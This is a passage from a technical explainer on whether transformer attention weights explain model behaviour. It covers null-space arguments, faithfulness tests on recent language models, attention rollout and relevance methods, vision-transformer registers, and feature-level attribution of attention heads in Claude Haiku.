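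In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter convincingly rebut the claim that one alternative set of weights discredits a heatmap. But a person can still misinterpret the heatmap. If "waste" and "was" both hold a summary of the review, the model may really have read that summary at "waste", and a reader who concludes that the word itself decided the model's output can be wrong.

### Why the weights can change without changing the output

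The 2019 searches were for weights that left the final prediction almost unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved that in long inputs, some changes to the weights leave a head's whole output exactly the same, because there are more weights than equations they must satisfy to preserve that output.

Let a be one row of T attention weights and V the matrix of value vectors, each with d entries. The output is aV. Adding a row of changes n to the weights gives

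(a + n)V = aV + nV,

so the output stays the same if nV = 0. The new weights still sum to one if the entries of n sum to zero. Together these conditions are d + 1 equations in T unknowns. When T is greater than d + 1, they always have solutions other than zero, with at least T − d − 1 independent directions to move in. For BERT, where d is 64, an input of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 such directions. The rows n with nV = 0 form the null space from which the argument takes its name.

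The three-token example from the first section has value vectors (0.1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This gives three equations in three unknowns, and the only solution is n = (0, 0, 0). Adding a fourth token with the value vector (0.3, 0.25) allows other solutions, because this vector equals half the first plus a quarter of the second and a quarter of the third. The change n = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, −1) moves weight from the fourth token to the others in those proportions. It sums to zero and leaves the output unchanged.

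| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | (0.320, 0.275) |
| Original plus 0.6 × n | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | (0.320, 0.275) |

A heatmap of the original weights would highlight the fourth token, and a heatmap of the altered weights would highlight the first.

The original weights limit how far the alternatives can differ from them, because no weight can fall below zero. If the original weights were 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first could range only from 0.95 to 0.975, and every permitted heatmap would look much the same. The theorem guarantees that alternatives exist in long inputs, but they may look much like the original.

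One response is to remove the part of the weights that can't affect the output. In the example, subtracting each row's component along n turns both rows into (0.318, 0.209, 0.209, 0.264), and any other weights with this output would give the same result. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) develop an idea of this kind, which they call efficient attention. They argue that the formal arguments against attention weights are incorrect, and that efficient attention can be computed, forms a proper set of weights and has a causal role in predictions that depend on context. Such a correction removes an ambiguity within a head, but it can't restore the link between a position and its original word. In the example, it also replaces a row that has one clear peak with a nearly flat row that the model never computed.

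*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that neither side of the wider dispute has definitive theoretical support and that both rely mainly on experiments.

### Attention to evidence against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap shows evidence for a prediction and evidence against it in the same colour. In the two-class example above, the word with a score of −1.2 pulls the average up, towards a positive prediction. If the model gives that word a large weight, a reader may mistake it for a reason behind the negative prediction.

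*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often explanations mark an input as supporting a prediction when it actually counts against it. The test removed or masked the input that an explanation ranked highest. If the explanation had marked that input as supporting the prediction, but the model became more confident without it, this counted as a violation. The paper compared nine explanation methods on recurrent and convolutional text classifiers and on models that answer questions about images, including two transformers. Raw attention was among the worst. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients, which can be negative, greatly reduced violations. Multiplying them by the lengths of the value vectors did not, because neither attention weights nor lengths can be negative.

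The reply about multiple explanations does not answer this objection. Two words can both be good reasons for a verdict, but a word that pushed the model away from that verdict is not a reason for it.

### Tests on recent language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested heatmaps on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2. They averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads and kept the 20% of tokens with the highest values. They then measured how much of the prediction survived:

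retained share = (score with the kept tokens − score with an empty input) / (score with the full input − score with an empty input).

A retained share means little by itself, because any fifth of a review may contain enough to classify it. Basu and Chakraborty therefore drew 50 random sets of tokens for each text, each the same size as the highlighted set. The win rate is the percentage of these random sets that the highlighted tokens beat. A heatmap no better than random selection would have a win rate of about 50%.

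The researchers also have to delete or replace the tokens outside the chosen set. Deletion leaves an unnatural fragment. For replacement, they fill the gaps with tokens from other texts, after screening out words that would give away an answer. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive, against 0.50 for an empty input. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, the score is 0.72, a retained share of 0.79. If random words fill the gaps, the score is 0.61 and the share 0.39. Switching from deletion to replacement lowers the win rate from 92% to 68% for the same heatmap.

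The table gives attention's win rates on four English datasets, with deletion first and replacement second. SST-2 and IMDB are used for sentiment classification, e-SNLI for inference between sentences, and AG News for classifying news by topic.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
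| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Attention usually beat chance, with win rates below 50% in only 4 of the 28 combinations with deletion and 7 with replacement. But many of the wins were narrow. Basu and Chakraborty use 60% as the threshold for calling an explanation faithful, and only 11 combinations exceeded it with both deletion and replacement. Neither the model nor the task alone predicts the result. On film reviews, Qwen's heatmaps were excellent while GPT-2's were worse than random tokens, but on AG News both models' win rates were within a few points of 66% with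 deletion.

The result can also depend on whether the test uses deletion or replacement. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both and treating a gap like this as real uncertainty about the heatmap.

They ran the same test on gradients. When the test deleted tokens, gradients did worse than random token choices in 14 of 28 combinations. In some of these failures, the gradient ranked the word "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous". This complicates the earlier correlation evidence, because when a heatmap disagrees with gradients, the heatmap may be the better explanation. However, gradients in these language models may behave differently from those in the recurrent classifiers of 2019, and the result doesn't account for the heatmaps' disagreement with leave-one-out scores.

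With the standard prompts, GPT-2 performed near chance, correctly classifying 52% of SST-2 sentences (chance is about 50%) and 31% of e-SNLI pairs (chance is about 33%). A heatmap can be faithful to a model this inaccurate, but it explains little about how a model does the task. GPT-2's attention win rate also varied from 43.4% to 72.7% with the wording of the SST-2 prompt. Averaging over all layers and heads combines syntactic heads with heads that mostly attend to a sink. A map from well-chosen heads, or from a method such as rollout that traces attention through the layers, might therefore do better or worse.

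Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used only the last layer, in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They blanked out tokens at random with probabilities based on the explanation's scores. Explanations that give high scores to many tokens would otherwise keep more of the text, so Huang and Chan rescaled the scores to make every method keep the same expected amount.

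When the model kept mainly the highly attended tokens, attention did better than random scores, averaging 0.461 against 0.365 over five datasets in one model and 0.493 against 0.427 in the other. When the highly attended tokens were removed, attention had no clear advantage, with 0.507 against 0.499 and 0.768 against 0.779. On short sentiment sentences, removing them changed the output less than random removal did in both models. Last-layer attention therefore seems to find tokens that are useful to keep, but to miss others that could substitute for them.

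Both 2026 studies change the text. Neither changes the attention itself, which is what the steering experiments in later sections do.

### Whether people find the maps useful

A heatmap could pass all these tests without helping anyone. Basu and Chakraborty compared the tokens attention highlighted in e-SNLI with those people had marked as reasons for the answer. In the three models they checked, the overlap barely correlated with the win rate (absolute correlation below 0.04), though with about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14. Maps that matched human reasons were no more likely to identify the tokens the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg described this difference between plausible and faithful explanations.

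*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested whether attention heatmaps help people predict when a model will be right or wrong. The study randomly assigned 180 participants without a background in machine learning to nine groups. All of them saw bird photographs with the model's classifications before making their predictions. One group saw no explanations, five saw heatmaps from different methods, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how a picture would have to differ for the model to give another answer.

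The five heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. People who saw explanations based on concepts or on changes to the picture did significantly better than the heatmap groups. They also rated their explanations' usefulness above 7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9, while the heatmaps averaged between 1.5 and 2.1.

Despite its title, the study did not use attention weights. Its model, VGG-16, is a convolutional network without the kind of attention layer described here, and its heatmaps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, which estimate the importance of image regions. The result gives reason to doubt that coloured regions help people anticipate an image classifier's mistakes. It is only suggestive about coloured words in a language model, because readers can at least tell what a highlighted word means, but can't tell whether a highlighted wing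 mattered for its colour, shape or pattern.

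## Combining attention across layers into one map

The heatmaps tested so far mostly came from one layer or from a plain average over all layers. Both ignore how earlier layers mix information between positions. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing the weights back to the input words.

### Rollout and flow

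Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, rollout averages the layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I.

The rule assumes that half of each new vector comes from the position itself and half from attention. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads of each layer first, then multiply the matrices of all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

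rollout = Â_L ⋯ Â₂ Â₁.

Suppose a model has two layers and two tokens that can attend to each other.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrix | [[0.9, 0.1], [0.6, 0.4]] | [[0.5, 0.5], [0.2, 0.8]] |
| Averaged with the identity | [[0.95, 0.05], [0.3, 0.7]] | [[0.75, 0.25], [0.1, 0.9]] |

In layer 2, token 2 gives token 1 a weight of only 0.2, but it had already received information from token 1 in layer 1. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes each rollout entry as a sum over paths, and here there are two. The path through position 1 contributes 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the path through position 2 contributes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Rollout therefore raises token 2's dependence on token 1 from 0.2 to 0.365. This result depends heavily on the assumed half, since it would be 0.66 without the identity matrices.

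Attention flow treats the same averaged weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could pass from an input token to a position in the top layer. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, 0.1 can pass through position 1 and 0.3 through position 2, so token 2's dependence on token 1 is 0.4. Its dependence on itself is 0.75. The two numbers add up to more than one because the method handles each input token separately. In deeper networks the paths share pipes, so finding the maximum takes a dedicated algorithm. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the input length multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

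They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". The model predicts from an added classification token, so they compared that token's row with two other measures of each word's importance. One was the gradient, and the other was blank-out, which replaces a word with an unknown-word marker and records the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

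| Measure of importance | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | Rollout to the last layer | Flow to the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow did much better than last-layer attention, whose weights were nearly uniform. But rollout hardly improved on the first layer's raw weights, which need no correction because each position there still holds its own word. The results were also much weaker when DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified the sentiment of 100 sentences. Correlations with gradients were 0.09 for last-layer attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

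Blanking out a word measures its causal effect, but the agreement between those effects and the map is only a correlation. Abnar and Zuidema did not change any attention weights, so their results can't show that information travelled along the paths that rollout adds up.

Abnar and Zuidema also warn against applying either method unchanged to models with a causal mask. If the second of two tokens divides its attention evenly in every layer, its averaged row is (0.25, 0.75). After 12 layers its own share is 0.75¹², or 0.03, and rollout gives the first token the other 97%, even though no head attended to it more than to the second token. In real models the first token is often an attention sink as well, which adds to the bias. They recommend first correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

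### Making the map depend on the class

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. It also counts every head equally and can't separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adds that the map is the same for every class, so if a photograph shows a dog and a cat, rollout gives one map for both.

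Their method adds two quantities for each attention weight. The gradient ∇A is the rate at which the chosen class's score would change if that weight rose slightly. The relevance R comes from working backwards through the network, feed-forward layers included. It starts as a total of 1 at the chosen class, and each operation divides the amount it receives among its inputs according to their contributions. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares so that the total stays at 1. For each layer they compute

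Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. They then multiply the Ā matrices through the layers, as in rollout, and read off the classification token's row.

The three-token example from the first section shows what the gradient adds. The head's output is (0.311, 0.090). Suppose the score for "dog" is the first number minus the second, and the score for "cat" is the second minus the first. For simplicity, the table uses the attention weight in place of R.

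| Token | Attention weight | Weight × gradient for "dog" | Weight × gradient for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.067 | −0.067 |
| Second | 0.245 | 0.245 | −0.245 |
| Third | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.090 |

With the negative entries set to zero, the map for "dog" highlights mainly the second token, and the map for "cat" highlights only the third. The gradient restores the effect of the value vectors and their signs. The final map still doesn't show evidence against a class, because setting negative entries to zero removes it.

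Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. They masked pixels in order of relevance in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and slowly when the least relevant are masked first. They also compared the maps with human-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. All scores are percentages.

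| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Pixels matching the outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 78.32 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 |

In the third row, the last layer alone, with gradients and relevance, beats full rollout on two of the three measures. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding gradients and relevance, and less from combining layers.

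Masking pixels gives causal evidence that the model's accuracy depends on those image regions, but not that the attention links in the map carried the information. Agreement with human outlines is evidence that the map looks plausible more than that it reflects how the model classifies the image, since a classifier may recognise a cow partly from the grass around it.

### Artefact tokens and registers

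Another defect of maps from large vision transformers is bright spots in empty parts of the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the spots to a few patches whose final vectors are about ten times as long as the others. In the largest version of DINOv2, a Meta model trained without labels, 2.37% of patch tokens had these long vectors. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to fall on patches that looked like their neighbours and so added little information.

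To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single patch vectors. A classifier identified the patch's position in the image 22.8% of the time from an artefact token, compared with 41.7% from an ordinary one. But on a benchmark of car photographs, a classifier given one randomly chosen artefact token was 85.2% accurate, compared with 10.8% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model discards the local content of uninformative patches and reuses their positions to store information about the whole image. If so, rollout is badly inaccurate at these positions, because it assumes that every position keeps half of its own content at each layer.

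The classifiers provide correlational evidence, because they detect information in the tokens whether or not the model uses it. Darcet and colleagues also intervened by training models with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image and that the model drops at the end. The artefacts disappeared, and a single register was enough to remove the visible ones. This is good causal evidence that the model used background patches because it had no better place to store information, though it doesn't establish what the model stored there.

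The registers helped some applications much more than others. On one dataset, a method that finds objects from the model's internal features, without labels, improved from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%. A cleaner map is also not necessarily more faithful, because attention that used to go to background patches can now go to registers, which have no position in the image and so don't appear on the map.

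Later work avoids retraining from scratch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) edits the activity of the neurons that create the long vectors, which tests their cause more directly. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds registers to an existing model by distillation and reports fewer artefacts. It is less clear whether every vision transformer has the problem. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the longest 2% of vectors in each model, so every model has some. One can tell whether they are artefacts only by comparing them with the model's other tokens.

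### Recent tests on images

Rollout still does better than chance in some recent tests. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) removed the highest-ranked parts of images from a small vision transformer's input. Rollout scored 0.221 (lower is better), compared with 0.480 for a random ranking and 0.492 for Grad-CAM, a method designed for convolutional networks. In a separate comparison, full rollout scored 0.211 and last-layer attention 0.367, so combining layers helped considerably here. On MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial defects, rollout again beat last-layer attention, but a method that masks random parts of the image and measures the effect on the output beat both.

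Rollout ignores the class being explained, which is a weakness when an image contains two kinds of object. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed patches from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, then subtracted one area under the curve from the other, so that higher scores are better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.269 and relevance propagation 0.340. On two-class images from another collection, rollout fell to 0.148 while relevance propagation rose to 0.403.

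Many newer vision models lack the kind of attention matrix that rollout needs. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, could compute rollout for only one of their seven vision transformers, because the others have no classification token that attends to the whole image. On that one model, rollout's maps were stable under small changes to the image but located objects poorly. They also found that faithfulness correlation, a common score that compares a map's values with the effects of removing random regions, hardly distinguishes between methods. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that, across 10 architectures and 14 methods, this score was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be computed. Rankings of maps based on this score alone therefore mean little.

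### Models that combine images and text

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its answer is harder to trace back to the input when it writes out its reasoning first, because information from the image can reach the answer through those words. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an officer's cap that supports an answer. A direct measure ranks the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the written reasoning raises it to 51st, and adding up all paths raises it to 2nd.

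Their method, VTRACE, uses attention weights and value vectors to build a matrix W of direct contributions between tokens, scaled so that its largest entry is about 1. It then adds up paths of every length:

γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + ⋯ = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I,

where γ sets how much longer paths count. Rollout's paths run from layer to layer, whereas these run from token to token. Yuan and colleagues also found that existing methods rank punctuation and answer letters above relevant parts of the image. VTRACE corrects for this by masking the whole image, then the whole text, then both, and rescaling the image scores to match the measured effects.

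They tested the ranking by removing tokens from the input of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and measuring how fast the likelihood of its original response fell. Like Chefer and colleagues' pixel masking, this is a causal test of the input tokens. On the MMStar benchmark, with image and text tokens ranked together, rollout scored 0.273, a relevance method called AttnLRP 0.219 and VTRACE 0.180 (lower is better). VTRACE has an advantage here because its correction uses nearly the same measurement as the test. The correction doesn't change the order of the image patches, so the image-only scores are a fairer comparison: 0.439 for rollout, 0.384 for AttnLRP and 0.352 for VTRACE.

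Researchers also use such maps to study why models make mistakes. *Tinted Frames* (2026) applied rollout to vision-language models and found that asking a question in yes/no or multiple-choice form lowered attention to the relevant object and raised attention to sinks. Because the researchers controlled the form of the question, they can conclude that it caused the change in attention, but this comparison alone doesn't show whether that change leads to wrong answers.

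In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared right and wrong answers on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a photograph. For each layer, they drew a graph with image patches as nodes, linking two patches if the attention weight from one to the other, averaged over heads, was at least 0.1. They measured the share of links that touched the object, using boxes that annotators had drawn around it. The share averaged 13.1% in 100 cases answered correctly and 4.2% in 100 answered incorrectly.

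Xi and colleagues call this a misallocation of attention, but the finding is only correlational. A large object covers more patches, so more links touch it, and it is also easier to recognise. POPE also includes questions about objects that aren't in the photograph. These objects have no box, so the averages depend on how many such questions each group contained. To show that misplaced attention causes the errors, researchers would need to move attention to the object and check whether wrong answers become right.

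Their other experiment did change the attention, by replacing the scores in selected heads and layers with random noise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy went from 86.5% to 87.5% on POPE, and from 63.3% to 62.9% on the mathematical benchmark MathVista. This is causal evidence that the model hardly needed the learned scores in those heads. It is also a problem for rollout, which counts every head equally, so its map can change when noise replaces scores that barely affect the answer.

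The result doesn't extend to attention in general, because Xi and colleagues chose the heads and layers by testing which ones were dispensable. In layers 21 to 27 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another open model, noise in a middle band of 30% of heads left accuracy on a large multiple-choice benchmark at 67.8%, compared with 66.8% for the unaltered model. Noise in all heads of the same layers reduced it to 30.1%. Early layers were also sensitive. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, noise in layers 2 to 13 cut accuracy on that benchmark from 48.7% to 30.5%.

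## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Rollout and its successors take the attention weights as given and trace where the information went. They don't explain why a head scored one token higher than another. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to explain this by splitting each score into contributions from recognisable properties of the two tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) builds this analysis into a viewer and applies it to four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. HeadVis sorts examples from a large dataset by how strongly the head attends in them, whereas BertViz draws a head's attention on one input. Seeing many examples matters because a head that looks simple on one task may do something quite different on other text.

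### Splitting a score into features

People can rarely interpret the individual numbers in a residual-stream vector. Dictionary learning rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's vectors from a few directions at a time. Researchers call these directions features and label each one from the texts in which it is active. One feature might be active on the word "Aunt" and another on names that follow a title. HeadVis uses 10 million features from a crosscoder, a related network that covers several layers at once.

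A token's vector then becomes x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + ⋯ + e, where each f is a feature's direction, each a is its strength, and e is the error, the part that the features miss. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, inserted this sum into the formula for the attention score. Multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features:

score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K gₙ) / √d + terms with biases or errors.

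Here aₘ and fₘ belong to the reading token, and bₙ and gₙ to the token it reads. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of properties, one from each token, contributed most to the score. OV attribution does the same for what the head copies by pairing features at the token read with features in the head's output.

The terms add up to a token's score, but its weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose the three tokens in the earlier example are line breaks in a poem, with scores 2, 1 and 0 as before, and the terms are as follows.

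| Contribution to the score | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preference for line breaks | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rhyme with the current word | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Errors | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention weight | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The preference for line breaks is the largest term in the first token's score. Yet removing it from all three tokens' scores would leave every weight unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Removing the rhyme term would cut the first token's weight to 0.355. Kamath and colleagues found a similar general preference in real heads that favour name tokens whatever the reading token is. They acknowledge that explaining a weight can require explaining why the head didn't attend elsewhere, and their method doesn't automatically identify the important competing tokens. It also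 leaves out some effects of position, since many models rotate queries and keys according to token position.

### Testing feature pairs by editing them

A list of feature pairs is only a hypothesis about the head, so Kamath and colleagues tested it by editing some of the features. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Induction heads are responsible for this completion. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head attends from the next A back to B and raises the probability of B.

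An induction head needs help from earlier heads, because the word "Sally" alone doesn't show that "Aunt" came before it. Kamath and colleagues found a group of earlier heads that attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" and write a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally". The induction heads then attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They suppressed the features only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores, so the rest of the model still received them. The result is therefore good evidence that these heads used the features to find "Sally".

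This effect required editing 3–10% of all heads. Freezing the attention of the other heads cut the number needed by more than half, apparently because later heads otherwise compensate for the edits.

In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow. They found heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others that do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also distinguished the correct sum 18+5=23 from the incorrect 18+6=23. It is not known how many other kinds of mismatch they detect.

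On a French prompt for the opposite of "small", suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar route in another model, where a few heads carry information from one position to another and turn "large" into "small". These case studies each cover a single prompt, so they can confirm a mechanism but can't establish how often a head uses it.

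### A head that matches rhymes

HeadVis helps users find induction heads by computing each head's average attention where text repeats literally. In Claude Haiku 3.5, early heads that score high on this measure often copy literally, while heads in the middle layers match more loosely. One of these middle-layer heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before.

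QK attribution pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution pairs "this token is a line break" with "the next token is a line break". The head therefore uses sound to choose where to attend, then copies the line break it finds there. A heatmap couldn't establish the role of sound, because a head that attends to any earlier line break could produce the same link. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages and heads that match "aunt" with "uncle".

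### One head with three functions

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. One of the heads involved attends from a line break to the previous one and helps the model work out how long the lines are. Luger and colleagues examined this head on a broad range of text and found that it also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model splits into those two tokens. They found that it connects the pieces of long words too, such as "interpret" and "ability".

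To check that these behaviours differed within the head and not just to a human reader, they plotted its queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which each varied most. All three plots showed separate clusters. Researchers call a head with several distinct behaviours polysemantic. The plots support this label but don't prove it, because the directions with the most variation don't necessarily determine the scores. Luger and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a stricter test in which they would construct three heads with one behaviour each and check whether together they reproduce the original.

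The years also show that an attribution can be right about every example examined and still give the wrong rule. On individual examples, QK attribution paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown any sign of that limit.

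### A head without a clear description

Kamath and colleagues found heads that help the model answer multiple-choice questions. In a question about when the Second World War ended, a "correct answer" feature is active at "1945". These heads attend there and carry the option's letter to the answer. Moving the feature to another option could change the model's answer.

In HeadVis, none of the strongest examples for one such answer-selection head were multiple-choice questions. The head also attends to sentiment labels and to speakers in a dialogue. In each case it copies content that the text is about to repeat. The attention score comes from a key feature that marks the content as relevant and a query feature that indicates the model is about to use it. These features differ from case to case. For example, the query feature for multiple choice never occurs with the key feature for sentiment.

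This leaves open whether the head has one general function or many similar ones. The plots showed a single cloud, which didn't settle the question. Luger and colleagues then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and found that the features nearby were other markers of relevant content. These features point in nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but the head's weights bring them together. When the same test was run on a year feature in the line-width head, all the neighbours concerned years.

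Luger and colleagues guess that the answer-selection head has one function, but they examined only a handful of examples. The description "attends to whatever is relevant" is also too vague to test, since nearly any example could be made to fit it. A person or another model could check a more precise description against the whole dataset and count the failures.

### Suppressing members of the same set

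The remaining head attends mostly between names of places and people, often favouring the name that seems less related. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi instead of Modrić, though only Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences of the form "… are all cities in …", each listing four cities from the named country and one from abroad. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Random guessing would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

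The head's weights explain the pattern. Before the head processes them, the vectors of a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). The country's query and its cities' keys have an average similarity of −0.47, compared with +0.01 for foreign cities. So the foreign city gets the attention mainly because the head lowers the scores of the cities that belong to the country.

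Results on ordinary text were much less tidy. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution showed that a Zambian feature was active at "a" and raised the score in combination with an Ivory Coast feature. The weight fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with Zambia's capital, Lusaka.

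The other 51 African countries, which serve as a control, had a median weight of 0.27, well above Zambia's but far below 0.87. Belonging to the same set can explain the difference between 0.08 and 0.27, but something more specific to Ivory Coast must account for the remaining gap up to 0.87.

The Zambian feature at "a" came from an earlier head, which attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity mentioned earlier in the text. That head's output contains the same Zambian features that the suppression head responds to at "a". The position of "a" therefore held information about Zambia although the word itself was irrelevant, an example of the mixing that Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT. Luger and colleagues traced this step through the features but don't report blocking the link between "a" and "chikumbuso", which would have tested the explanation directly.

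They also don't claim to have explained the whole head. Some of its examples have nothing to do with places, and others involve several places, all from the same region.

### Functions spread across several heads

A single function may be spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone, which researchers call attention superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it in *Progress on Attention*, a note from April 2025, by training a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. The replacement had 100,000 features, and each moved between tokens using its own learned mixture of the original heads' attention matrices. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to achieve the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret.

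Another experiment suggested that functions also spread across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, one for each layer.

Jermyn and colleagues considered this significant evidence, though they asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a colleague. A mixture of heads is also more flexible than a single head, so it would probably do somewhat better even without superposition. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that superposition exists but wrote, "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM". The heads that control line breaks aren't an example, because each makes sense on its own.

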